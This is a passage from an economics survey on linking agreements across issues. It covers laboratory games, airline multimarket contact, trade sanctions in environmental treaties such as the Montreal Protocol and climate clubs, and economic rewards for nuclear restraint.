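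In the second experiment, students with a single partner did cooperate more in the hard game, by 12 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But they cooperated somewhat less in the easy game, so their average cooperation rate over both games was 60 per cent, against 57 per cent for students with different partners. That gap is again too small to mean much. At least one agreement worked in 51 per cent of cases with a single partner and in 60 per cent with different partners.

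### How the students reacted to a breach

Students clearly did link the games. Take a student in the first experiment, at δ = 0.5, who cooperated in both games and met a defection in one of them. The next round went as follows:

| Student's next move | Same partner | Different partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates in both games** | 25% | 15% |
| **Cooperates in one game** | 45% | 68% |
| **Defects in both games** | 30% | 17% |

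Having a single partner made students respond more harshly to the breach on average, but it also made more of them overlook it entirely. The theory also predicts that students with a single partner will be more likely to stop cooperating in both games at once. Among students who had cooperated in both games and then stopped, 60 per cent of those with a single partner defected in both at once, compared with 34 per cent of those with two.

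The second experiment shows the link within a single round. When a partner defected in the hard game, 60 per cent of the students who had cooperated there retaliated by defecting in the easy game, compared with 27 per cent of those who played the easy game with someone else. The link also ran from the easy game to the hard one. In the published appendix, Laferrière and colleagues estimate that after mutual cooperation in the easy game, a student was 31 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round's hard game if they played both games with the same partner, and only about 1 point more likely if they played them with different partners.

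### Why cooperation did not rise

Linkage secures both agreements only if each party expects the other to cooperate and to punish any breach. The students rarely expected this. At δ = 0.5, 60 per cent of those with a single partner began a match by cooperating in both games. If partners chose independently, both would have done so in only about 36 per cent of matches. In the rest, at least one partner would have breached in the first round, and linkage could then have spread the breach from one game to the other.

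The thresholds also predicted poorly what the students would try. At δ = 0.1, where the theory rules out any cooperation, more than 40 per cent still began by cooperating in both games. Laferrière notes that in earlier experiments with a single game, cooperation rose gradually as δ moved further above the threshold. The first result might therefore be due to too small a margin, since the linked pair needed 0.38 and the students had 0.5, but this is less convincing given that overall cooperation still barely differed in the second experiment, where the margin was very large.

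Inconsistent punishment is probably part of the explanation. If partners always retaliated in the easy game, cheating in the hard one would gain a student only 6 points in that round. With a 60 per cent chance of retaliation, a student who defects in both games gains about 40 on average. Punishment in later rounds could still make this unprofitable, but a student whose breach has just gone unpunished has reason to doubt that it will come. Linkage of this kind is often too unreliable to prevent a breach, but it is common enough to increase both sides' losses when one occurs.

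Laferrière finds it puzzling that the students didn't avoid the damage, because partners who do badly by linking the games could treat them separately. But both partners would have to do so, and the students weren't allowed to talk. Each had to guess from a few rounds of play whether the other would respond to a breach in one game or in both. Negotiators can settle that question in a treaty. In their presentation slides, Laferrière and colleagues say that their findings challenge the idea that linking independent policy issues cannot harm global cooperation. The results do show that linking can harm cooperation when people improvise the link, but they are weaker evidence about links whose terms the parties have agreed in advance.

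### When the second agreement is worth a lot

In a follow-up experiment, the same team replaced the easy game with a stag hunt, in which each player can go for a large prize that takes two or a small one that a player can get alone. If each expects the other to go for the large prize, neither has any reason to cheat, so this agreement holds without punishment. Players can also threaten to settle for the small prize if someone defects in the prisoner's dilemma. That threat should have made cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma possible for students with a single partner but not for those with two.

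Laferrière found that when students played the two games at once, those with a single partner cooperated no more in the prisoner's dilemma and reached the large prize less often. When they played the prisoner's dilemma first, the earlier pattern returned, and more of them succeeded in both games and more failed in both. *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2025) reports that having a single partner could reduce cooperation in both games and lowered earnings. Many students punished a defection only in the game where it had happened, which didn't deter enough breaches. The occasional punishment across games then undermined both agreements.

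Laferrière suggests that the stronger threat may have been less believable because carrying it out would have hurt the victim more. This is the problem of forgiveness again, though here the students could not renegotiate openly.

### Why earlier experiments disagree

Earlier laboratory studies found mixed evidence on whether meeting in several markets helps firms collude. According to Montez and colleagues, Phillips and Mason's *Mutual Forbearance in Experimental Conglomerate Markets* (1992) and a study of communication and market sharing by Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2021) give some support to the idea that it does. Güth, Häger and colleagues found no such effect in *Testing Forbearance Experimentally* (2016), and Yang, Kawamura and Ogawa found a negative effect in *Experimental Multimarket Contact Inhibits Cooperation* (2016).

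An earlier version of the Güth study, Güth, Häger and colleagues (2010), compared players who kept the same rival with players who met strangers. Those with a fixed rival cooperated more. Yet firms that competed in several markets didn't compete less, and if anything they competed harder.

Differences in design make these results hard to compare. Of the studies that Montez and colleagues reviewed, only the one by Yang and colleagues ended games at random with a known probability. In the others, players may have known when the game would end, or held different beliefs about it, and either would affect how much they had to lose. The number of rounds remaining also determines whether linkage should help. In the Lausanne games, linkage matters only when the continuation probability, δ, is between 0.38 and 0.52, so an experiment that used 0.75 would find no effect even if the theory were correct.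 None of the earlier studies varied δ.

Yang and colleagues compared people who played one game with people who played two games with the same partner. The second group could link their games, but they also had twice as many decisions to make, so a difference between the groups might not come from linking. An experiment with 316 students in the UK by Rossetti and colleagues shows how much the number of decisions can matter. Each player could give up 2 points so that a partner gained 4 points in one game or 3 points in the other. The table shows how often they did so over the first 20 rounds.

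| | One game only | Both games, same partner | Both games, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner receives 4** | 78.6% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| **Partner receives 3** | 70.3% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

The gap in cooperation between the first two columns seems to come from playing a second game rather than from linkage. Students who played with different partners cooperated just as little, and most of the gap was there in the first round, before anyone had a breach to punish. Playing a second game could also explain the negative result of Yang and colleagues.

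A clean test therefore gives everyone the same two games and changes only whether they face one partner or two. The chance that the games continue must also be known, and set so that the weaker agreement can hold only if it is linked to the stronger one. The Lausanne experiments meet these conditions. The British experiment meets the most important one, the comparison between one partner and two. In both the Lausanne and British experiments, having a single partner didn't raise cooperation.

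Rossetti and colleagues also found evidence that people link their games. They estimate that students who played both games with the same partner cooperated in the more valuable game 91 per cent of the time if that partner had just cooperated in both, but only 65 per cent of the time if the partner had cooperated in that game and defected in the other. When students played each game with a different partner, the figures were 86 and 84 per cent.

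### What simulated players learn

In the simulations by Donahue and colleagues, described earlier, players who could link their games learned to cooperate more. Rossetti and colleagues reproduced this result with a different learning rule. Each player occasionally compares its earnings with what a randomly chosen alternative strategy would have earned, and is more likely to switch if the improvement is larger. Players with the same partner in both games learned to cooperate fully only if that partner had cooperated in both. Players with a different partner in each game cooperated less than players with only one game.

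The researchers then gave the simulated players some human limitations. One was narrow bracketing, which here means changing one's behaviour in one game without considering how the change will affect the other. A player with this habit might start cheating in the easy game for the extra points and overlook the cooperation it will lose in the hard one. Narrow bracketing reduced cooperation between players who shared both games, sometimes below the level players reached with only one game.

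Poor memory, by contrast, made cooperation more common when players had a single partner. Some players sometimes forgot in which of the two games their partner had defected. They couldn't reliably punish the defection in the right game, so they had more reason to respond to any defection in both. The simulations can therefore produce more or less cooperation depending on which human limitations they include, and the laboratory results are closer to the versions with less cooperation.

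Linked games can also promote cooperation without any punishment. In *Emergent route towards cooperation in interacting games* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2021), simulated players sit on a grid, play two games with their neighbours and copy neighbours who do well. If players judge each game by its own payoffs, cooperation dies out once cheating a cooperative neighbour yields about 4 per cent more than cooperating with one. If they judge each game by the payoffs in the other, nearly everyone cooperates even when cheating yields almost twice as much. But the players never react to a breach. Clusters of cooperators spread because their members do well and others copy them, and the effect disappears if players can meet anyone in the population. The model therefore provides little evidence on whether a threat on one issue can enforce an agreement on another.

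### Airlines and other markets

Firms have more at stake than students and more time to learn how their rivals respond. Airlines are useful to study because the same few companies compete on many routes, and each route is a separate market. In *Living by the "Golden Rule"* (1994), Evans and Kessides found that US airlines charged higher fares on routes where they faced rivals they also met on many others. The golden rule is that an airline leaves its rivals' important routes alone in the hope that they will do the same for it. Ciliberto and Williams (2014) estimated how far airlines' pricing departed from ordinary competition, and also found that airlines competed less with rivals they met on more routes.

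Eizenberg and colleagues list similar findings for banks, cement, chemicals, mobile telephony, rail freight and timber retailing. Most studies find that firms compete less when they meet in more markets.

It is much harder to show that meeting on many routes causes airlines to charge more. Suppose two large airlines meet on 200 routes and charge high fares, while two small ones meet on 5 and charge low fares. The large airlines may be avoiding a price war that could spread across their networks. But they may also control more of the gates at busy airports or carry more business travellers, which could let them charge more even if they ignored their other routes. Airlines also choose where to fly. If they prefer routes where competition is already weak, high fares will lead to contact, even if contact also raises fares.

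Tracking the same routes over time controls for permanent differences between them, but contact between airlines usually changes because one enters, leaves or merges, which can affect fares directly. Cartel records are also limited because researchers mostly see cartels that the authorities discovered or a member reported, and these may differ from the ones that stayed hidden.

Even a convincing causal estimate wouldn't show that firms pool their incentive constraints, because firms that meet often may become better at predicting each other or find more occasions to communicate. Evidence for pooling would have to show that contact matters most in markets where the firms have different amounts of slack, as the theory predicts.

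### Estimating the constraints directly

Eizenberg and colleagues used a method that doesn't require a change in contact. They studied packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two firms lead both markets, and calculated how much pooling could help the firms.

They first estimated how shoppers respond to prices, using monthly sales data. They then worked out the firms' costs by assuming that the observed prices were competitive. From demand and costs, they calculated what each firm would earn if both kept prices high, if it undercut the other once, and if both went back to competing. An incentive constraint depends only on these three profits. Finally, they looked for the most profitable prices that the two firms could sustain, first with a separate constraint for each product and then with one constraint for both.

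Pooling could raise profits and average prices by less than one percentage point. Smaller competitors limit what the two leaders can gain from high prices. Pooling also helps most when each leader has a large advantage in a different market, which is not the case here.

This estimate depends on a discount factor that Eizenberg and colleagues chose so that the firms couldn't collude fully without the link, because otherwise the link would add nothing. They also assumed that firms expect today's costs and demand to last forever and that any breach ends collusion for good. The result shows what the firms could achieve, but not that they tried. It also covers only two products, so it doesn't contradict the airline studies, where companies may meet on hundreds of routes. But it does show that rivals can gain little from meeting in more than one market, even in theory.

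The method could also help competition authorities assess mergers that look harmless. Suppose firms A and B compete in coffee, and firms B and C compete in hummus. If A buys C, neither market becomes more concentrated, but A and B now compete in both. An authority could use the estimated constraints to predict whether this would let the two firms raise prices.

Such calculations treat each firm as a single decision-maker. But the manager who sets the price of coffee may earn a bonus on coffee alone and have no reason to care about a price war in hummus. The firm then behaves like the simulated players with narrow bracketing. Head office can restore the link by setting both prices or by rewarding managers for the company's total profit. Whether two firms pool their constraints may therefore depend as much on their internal organisation as on how many markets they share.

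## Can trade gains enforce environmental agreements?

Governments, unlike rival firms, can write a linked penalty into a treaty. They did so in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The original Article 4, in UNEP's text, required members to stop importing these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop importing listed products that contained them. UNEP's amended text extends the import ban to more groups of chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

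### Banning trade with outsiders

A country outside the treaty still benefits when others protect the ozone layer, so it has a reason to let them bear the cost. According to Conconi, Scott Barrett's *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) was the first formal model of how trade policy can overcome this free-riding. A ban on trade with outsiders can bring every country into the treaty, leaving no country subject to the ban.

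Suppose each country trades with 100 others, trade with each partner is worth 1, and staying outside an environmental treaty saves a country 20. Members and outsiders don't trade with each other. If 80 of the other countries have joined, a country that joins gets 80 − 20 = 60, while one that stays out gets 20 from trading with the remaining outsiders. If only 40 have joined, joining gives it 20 and staying out gives it 60. The tipping point is 60 other members, where both choices give 40.

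Full membership and no membership are both stable. If every country joins, none loses any trade. But the first few to join would lose most of their trade and do little for the ozone layer, so each would rather wait for others to join.

A minimum-participation condition solves this problem. If the treaty binds nobody until more than 60 countries have ratified it, a country can sign early without risk, and once the treaty takes effect, every remaining country does better by joining. Article 16 in UNEP's text required at least 11 ratifications, from members accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. The share of consumption probably mattered more than the number of countries, because a ban by 11 small markets would have put little pressure on other countries to join.

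The condition also makes the threat easier to believe, because a small group that refused to trade with everyone else would mostly hurt itself, while a large group loses little by shutting out the few countries outside it. The ban also keeps CFC producers from moving to a non-member country and shipping their products back.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites evidence that the ban worked in this way. Ulrich Wagner's 2015 study of the treaty found that early ratification by some countries caused others to ratify because of the trade restrictions.

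Other measures supported the ban, however. China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay poorer countries' compliance costs. The OECD counts this financing among the treaty's main innovations, along with its close use of scientific advice and its procedures for tightening the limits over time and handling non-compliance. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, also credits a combination of credible sanctions and well-designed compliance rules.

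Some economists argued that the treaty merely recorded what each country would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did make a difference, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the money.

The ban was also narrow, covering only the chemicals that the treaty controlled and products containing them. It did not restrict non-members' trade in other goods, such as wheat or textiles. This kept the cost to members low, but it also makes the treaty's success weak evidence of what would happen if governments put general market access at stake.

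### Climate clubs

Carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and most of the harm from one country's emissions falls on other countries. In the simple model that opens *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), a government that considers only its own losses sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the global damage from a tonne of emissions. With ten equal countries, each would charge a tenth of the efficient price.

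Nordhaus proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He built a model of 15 regions to see how high the tariff would need to be. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The table gives its net gain in billions of dollars a year.

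| | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tariff on outsiders** | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| **4% tariff on outsiders** | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

More than two-thirds of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. The tariffs it would avoid are worth only $15.6 billion. As more countries join, there are fewer outsiders to tax, so avoiding tariffs from everyone else has to become the main reason to belong.

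Nordhaus then tried 44 combinations of tariff and carbon price. Without a tariff, no region joined.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariff at which the club achieves nearly all its possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| **$12.50** | 9% | At most 3% |
| **$25** | 18% | At most 3% |
| **$50** | 36% | 5% |
| **$100** | 72% | Not reached at 10% |

A club with a high target carbon price can achieve less than one with a lower target. At a target of $100 and a middling tariff, most regions prefer to pay the tariff rather than join. The club then has few members, so its tariffs cover little of the world's trade, and the average carbon price is lower than with a target of $50. Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty without trade penalties, and the group broke up in every run.

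### Is a club tariff protectionism?

Unlike many linked punishments, these tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, so outsiders may suspect that the climate is an excuse. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on which the WTO's rules rest, allows governments to restrict trade to protect health or conserve natural resources. As Conconi notes, they may not use this exception for arbitrary discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade.

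A uniform tariff would be hard to defend on those grounds, since it would apply equally to shoes, software and steel. Nordhaus assumes that governments would amend trade law to allow it. The best safeguard against abuse is probably that the treaty fixes the tariff in advance and lets an outsider end it by adopting the carbon price. A member that wanted trade protection for its own sake would dislike a club that every country could join.

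Approval by many countries should also help. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret past WTO rulings as more favourable to multilateral measures than to unilateral ones.

### Who has to join first?

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) allows for retaliation in a more detailed model with 18 industries. A few founding members set a carbon price and the tariffs that would benefit them most, and every other country then decides whether to join. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which all of them would join.

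| Founders | Carbon price per tonne | Cut in world emissions | Share of the cut under ideal carbon taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU and US** | $53 | 18.6% | About 45% |
| **EU, US and China** | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The EU alone could achieve about 33 per cent of the ideal cut. A larger founding group can demand more because an outsider loses more if it is shut out of the group's markets.

These results assume that the founders are committed, which is a large assumption for China, whose market would add most to the threat. Nordhaus calculated the carbon price each region would choose for a club if the global damage were $25 a tonne. The EU would choose $38, the United States $28 and China only $14.

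The burden would also fall unevenly. In Nordhaus's simulations with tariffs, the EU joined in 83 per cent of cases, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa often lost whether or not it joined, because its economy emits so much carbon that both the carbon price and the tariff were expensive. India gained in every case because climate change would hurt it badly, so poorer countries don't all have the same interests. Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, add that part of the cost of one country's carbon tax falls on consumers elsewhere.

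Iverson (2024) proposes a two-tier club that requires less of some members. The EU and the United States would form the first tier, and countries in the second would avoid tariffs if they charged a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. In Iverson's model, the club achieves a third of the efficient cut in emissions, four and a half times the cut countries would make without coordination.

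Another answer is to share the revenue. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* describes such payments as necessary to keep countries in the club that would otherwise lose their gains from trade. The Montreal Protocol's fund served the same purpose. Without such payments, a club might still force poor countries to join, but they would have good reason to leave as soon as the threat weakened.

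### What if only some countries join?

Barrett and Dannenberg have a more basic worry about clubs, which is that once outsiders can retaliate, linkage can at best create a situation like the Montreal example, where everyone joins or nobody does. The tipping point is then always more than half of the other countries, so a government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will stay out.

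An experiment with 600 students in groups of five tested whether trade gains can enforce environmental agreements. In each round, each student chose whether to contribute to a project that benefited the whole group. If the group linked trade to the project, contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other. The table shows a student's payoff in the version where trade was worth most.

| Others who contribute | No link: contribute | No link: don't | Link: contribute | Link: don't |
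|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| **2** | 18 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| **3** | 20 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| **4** | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Without the link, a student always did better by not contributing. The link made contributing the better choice if at least three of the four others contributed. In a second version, where trade was worth a third as much, contributing was better only if all four others contributed.

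The groups played five rounds without a link, then voted on it before each later block of five rounds. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote imposed the link on everyone, and all members could still choose whether to contribute. Under the multilateral rule, the link needed three of the five votes, or four in the version with less valuable trade, and those who voted for it had to contribute.

| | Groups that tried the link, of 20 | Result |
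|---|---|---|
| **Valuable trade, unilateral** | 19 | 15 succeeded, 4 failed |
| **Valuable trade, multilateral** | 19 | Almost all succeeded |
| **Less valuable trade, unilateral** | 20 | Fewer than half succeeded |
| **Less valuable trade, multilateral** | 15 | All succeeded |

Students did worse when only some of them contributed than when nobody did. If two students contributed under the link in the first version, they got 7 each and the other three got 15 each. If nobody had contributed, all five would have got 17. Groups seldom recovered from failure. In 15 of 18 cases under the unilateral rule, they kept failing or gave up the link.

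Groups adopted the link more slowly under the multilateral rule. When trade was less valuable, only 40 per cent adopted it at the first vote, compared with all of them under the unilateral rule. But a group that hesitated could still adopt it later, and three-quarters eventually did.

Voting alone didn't explain the difference, because groups did no better than under the unilateral rule when a majority could adopt the link without having to contribute. In the published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

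In the laboratory, though, a computer enforced the commitment, whereas real members could ratify and then cheat. The experiment is therefore good evidence only about getting countries to join, which Barrett has argued is harder than getting them to comply. Its design also assumed that trade cooperation would survive if the group never linked it, so it can't show how often a failed link would start a trade war.

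### Charging for carbon at the border

The EU has instead chosen a Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers roughly what EU producers pay for their emissions. If making a tonne of steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €75, the importer will owe up to €150 once the scheme is fully in place, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home.

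The EU's carbon border charge has applied since 1 January 2026 to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 shipments in February 2027. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 while it withdraws the same industries' free emission allowances. *Fertilising Climate Policy* (Stepanyan, 2026) puts free allowances at roughly 66 per cent of the emissions that the EU's carbon market covers. The EU gives them out to keep production from moving to countries with laxer rules, and the border charge is meant to do this instead.

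A club tariff punishes a country for its policy, while the EU's border charge applies only to particular goods. A country with no climate policy pays nothing on the shirts it sells to the EU or the steel it uses at home. A government has some reason to tax its exporters' carbon, because it then keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU, but it can limit the tax to the exports the charge covers.

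Farrokhi and Lashkaripour expect little from border taxes. Even well-designed ones would cut world emissions by only another 1.3 per cent, which is 3.4 per cent of the excess emissions that free-riding causes. The taxes apply only to traded goods. They also lower world energy prices, which encourages countries without a carbon tax to burn more. And in the model the taxes depend on the average emissions of a national industry, so a single firm gains nothing by becoming cleaner. This last weakness applies less to the EU's scheme, which lets importers report a plant's verified emissions.

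Exporting countries have called the charge protectionist, and Russia brought a complaint to the WTO in 2025. The EU has a better defence than a climate club would, since it asks importers to pay what its own producers pay. A steelmaker in a poor country may still find it unfair to pay a European price for a problem that rich countries did most to cause. Returning the revenue to poorer exporters would ease that burden without weakening each firm's incentive to cut emissions.

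### Tariffs that depend on the forest

Trade penalties are particularly hard to use against deforestation. Once a country has turned forest into pasture, sanctions won't bring the trees back, and both sides would rather trade. *Trade and Trees* (Harstad 2024) shows that the country can even clear its forest faster as a result, because it expects better access to foreign markets when there is nothing left to protect.

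*Trade, Trees, and Contingent Trade Agreements* (Harstad 2022) proposes tariffs that vary with forest cover. In the model, a government in the South decides how much land to clear before it trades with the North. An ordinary free trade agreement leads the government to clear more, because lower tariffs make farming more profitable and because it no longer has to hold back production to keep the North from raising its tariff.

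Under a contingent agreement, for example, Brazil could sell beef and soy to the EU without tariffs as long as its forest remained intact. If satellites showed the forest shrinking, the EU would gradually raise its tariff. A moderate tariff lowers the price Brazilian exporters receive, which benefits the EU at Brazil's expense. The EU would therefore want to apply it, and Brazil could not offer a different pair of tariffs that both sides would prefer.

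This protects the threat from renegotiation but also limits it. If the tariff rose so far that both sides lost, they would agree to lower it. Harstad's solution is to add a reward by letting the South keep its own tariff on Northern goods while its forest remains large.

In Harstad's illustration for Brazil, a doubling of Asian demand under free trade would increase the country's agricultural area by 27 per cent. A contingent agreement with the EU would keep that growth below 18 per cent, and one with both the EU and the United States would keep it below 10 per cent. With three large partners, growth would be less than 1 per cent. More partners help because Brazil can otherwise sell to buyers who don't care about the forest.

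These figures are rough. Harstad says a serious calibration is beyond the paper's scope. Kane (2023), in *A New Kind of Trade Deal Could Help Protect the World's Tropical Forests*, reports 14 per cent for an agreement with the EU and 3 per cent for one with the EU and the United States.

The scheme also needs a government that controls how much land people clear, because a single rancher has no effect on the national tariff and will ignore it. Harstad thinks this assumption is reasonable for Brazil, where research has found that government policy determines the rate of deforestation in the Amazon.

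### Clauses on paper and clauses in force

Most environmental clauses in trade agreements are much weaker than this. Conconi describes a comparison by Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir of 14 EU and 14 US agreements. The EU agreements contained almost four times as many commitments outside the WTO's mandate as the US ones, but many of them were not legally enforceable. Of 279 agreements in a larger dataset, more than a third had some enforceable commitments of this kind.

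The EU has a poor record of enforcing the sustainability chapters of its trade agreements. Harstad recounts that in 2020 France and the Netherlands admitted a lack of progress in compliance with these chapters. They proposed cutting tariffs in stages as partners complied, and withdrawing particular cuts after a breach. Harstad also cites Ferrari and colleagues (2021), who found that the existing chapters had little effect.

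Specific environmental clauses seem to work better. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta used satellite data to compare forest loss after different agreements took effect. Deforestation rose after agreements without provisions on forests or biodiversity. In similar agreements with such provisions, the provisions offset the entire increase. Most of the effect occurred in tropical developing countries.

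Governments willing to sign a forest clause may already have planned to protect their forests. The study compared otherwise similar agreements to try to account for this. Even if the clauses caused the difference, the threat of lost trade may not be the reason. A clause can also bring money and inspectors, or strengthen an environment ministry against its domestic rivals. The study measured what governments had signed, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

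A few governments have carried out their threats. In 2017 the United States used the illegal logging annex of its trade agreement with Peru to block timber from a Peruvian exporter whose earlier shipments had included illegally cut wood. Two years later, after the United States demanded formal consultations, Peru reversed a decision that had weakened its forest inspectorate. Both disputes were about timber and forests, and the United States did not restrict Peru's other exports.

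The EU has found it easier to withdraw trade benefits where it grants them unilaterally. Borchert, Conconi, Di Ubaldo and Herghelegiu (2021), in *The Pursuit of Non-Trade Policy Objectives in EU Trade Policy*, explain that reciprocal trade agreements leave the EU little room to vary tariffs, because WTO rules require the parties to remove them on nearly all their trade. The EU withdrew its unilateral tariff preferences for developing countries from Myanmar in 1997 and Belarus in 2007 over labour rights. It partly withdrew them from Cambodia in 2020, mainly over human rights. None of these cases was about the environment. Belarus accepted the higher tariffs instead of meeting the EU's demands.

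The EU's most usable threat, withdrawing trade preferences, applies only to countries poor enough to qualify for them. The EU can reply that it doesn't owe anyone these preferences. But a rich partner that breaks a similar environmental promise usually keeps its market access, which is hard to justify on environmental grounds.

Enforcement also depends on who monitors compliance. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* examines the positions of 32 US environmental groups on trade deals between 2002 and 2023. Groups with close ties to international environmental organisations were more likely to support linking trade to the environment. Those ties gave them both information about breaches and allies who could press the government to act. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which had such ties, supported the deals more than the Sierra Club did, although both were campaigning against illegal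 logging. The groups that stayed sceptical had reason to be, because a government that wants good trade relations may choose to ignore a breach.

### Russia's signature

Trade gains can also persuade a country to join an agreement without making it comply afterwards. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if it included industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia, which accounted for about 17 per cent.

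Russia needed the EU's agreement to join the WTO. The two settled terms in May 2004, and President Vladimir Putin said the EU's flexibility would help speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified it in November, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

The timing and Putin's remark make an exchange likely, though Russia had other reasons to ratify. Its emissions were far below its Kyoto limit because Soviet industry had collapsed, so it could comply without effort and hoped to sell its unused allowances. The EU got the ratification it needed, but not a cut in Russian emissions.

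The exchange also gave the EU no leverage over what Russia did next. The EU had already agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and no rule made Russia's membership depend on its climate policy. Russia joined the WTO in 2012 and took on no new target for Kyoto's second period, which began in 2013.

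## Can economic rewards hold an arms agreement together?

Governments that offer economic rewards for arms restraint can lose their leverage, as the EU did with Russia. The stakes are higher with arms, because a rival can take the reward and then go back to building weapons. Governments have still tried this many times, offering fuel, reactors, loans and sanctions relief.

### Paying a rival not to build

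The political scientist William Spaniel calls these bargains "butter-for-bombs" agreements. Nuclear weapons are expensive, and a government may want them mainly to get better terms in its disputes with other states. If another state offers most of those terms now, the government can avoid the cost of building the weapons, and the two states can share the savings. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models this as a bargain that the two states renew in every period.

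Suppose that each period two states divide 100 points, which could stand for territory, trade or influence. One state, the rival, gets 30 without nuclear weapons and could insist on 50 with them. Building them takes one period and uses up 15 of the rival's points. The table shows each side's total at δ = 0.5.

| | Rival | Other state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival gets 30 and builds** | 65 | 120 | 185 |
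| **Rival gets 35 and holds back** | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| **Rival gets 30 and holds back** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The other state would most like to pay 30 and see no weapons, but the rival does better by building if it is paid only 30. A payment of 35 is just enough, because a rival that took it and built anyway would get 35 − 15 + 50 = 70, the same as if it held back. The two states save 15 points, of which the rival gets 5 and the other state gets 10.

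The lowest payment that works is the rival's share with weapons minus the cost of building them × (1 − δ)/δ, which here is 50 − 15 = 35. The payer keeps paying because the rival can still build weapons. If the payer went back to 30, it would save 5 points now but lose 15 in every later period, when it would have to concede 50 instead of 35.

Such deals are possible only under certain conditions. If building cost the rival more than 20, it would hold back even at 30, and nobody would need to pay it. If weapons would shift the balance very far, the other state might prefer to attack before the rival finished them, and in the model a credible threat of attack deters building without payment. The cost has to be small enough to bear but large enough to be unattractive, according to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a commentary on an early version of the model.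 A rival also has to make both its threat to build and its promise to stop believable. Volpe argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that the harder a state threatens to build, the harder it is to convince others that it will stop if they pay.

Even a payment that would otherwise be large enough can fail if the rival expects to lose its bargaining power. Suppose other states are about to cut off the rival's supplies, so that from next period it can no longer build and the payment it receives falls back to 30. Holding back is worth 35 + 30 = 65, while building now is worth 70. Paying more this period doesn't help, because the rival can collect the money while it builds. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel gave this as one of two main reasons states build despite being offered concessions. *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2019)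 applies the same reasoning to a state that is safe from attack today but expects to become vulnerable.

More than five times as many states could have built nuclear weapons as did, and Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, attributes the difference to agreements. That probably overstates the role of economic rewards. Canada had the technology early and never tried to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan had American military protection, which is also a concession, but not an economic one.

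### Who goes first

The timing of the reward matters as much as its size. A lump sum paid on signing has the weakness described earlier. At δ = 0.5, the rival's extra 5 points per period are worth 10 in total. If it gets all 10 at once and 30 a period afterwards, building is then worth 65 and restraint only 60.

If the rival has to disarm first, it bears the risk instead. Once it has destroyed its factories and given up its material, the payer can return to 30 without fearing the consequences. Each side therefore wants the other to go first, and the usual compromise is to exchange many small steps.

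A steady flow of rewards lets either side respond to a breach, but also lets either side end the deal. In the example, a payer whose δ falls below 0.25 will cut the payments even if it knows the rival will then build. A new government may do the same because it thinks its predecessor overpaid, or because it expects to stop the rival by force.

Rewards also differ in how easily the provider can withdraw them. It can stop monthly oil shipments at once, but it can't recover money it has released from a frozen bank account or the knowledge engineers have gained from running a reactor.

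### Reactors in return for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made technology part of the reward. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear power, and members agreed to share equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Members can go on receiving technology for as long as they comply, and any member can leave at three months' notice.

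The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the members' nuclear sites. At first its inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member, only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has offered more intrusive inspections since 1997, but each government has to agree to them.

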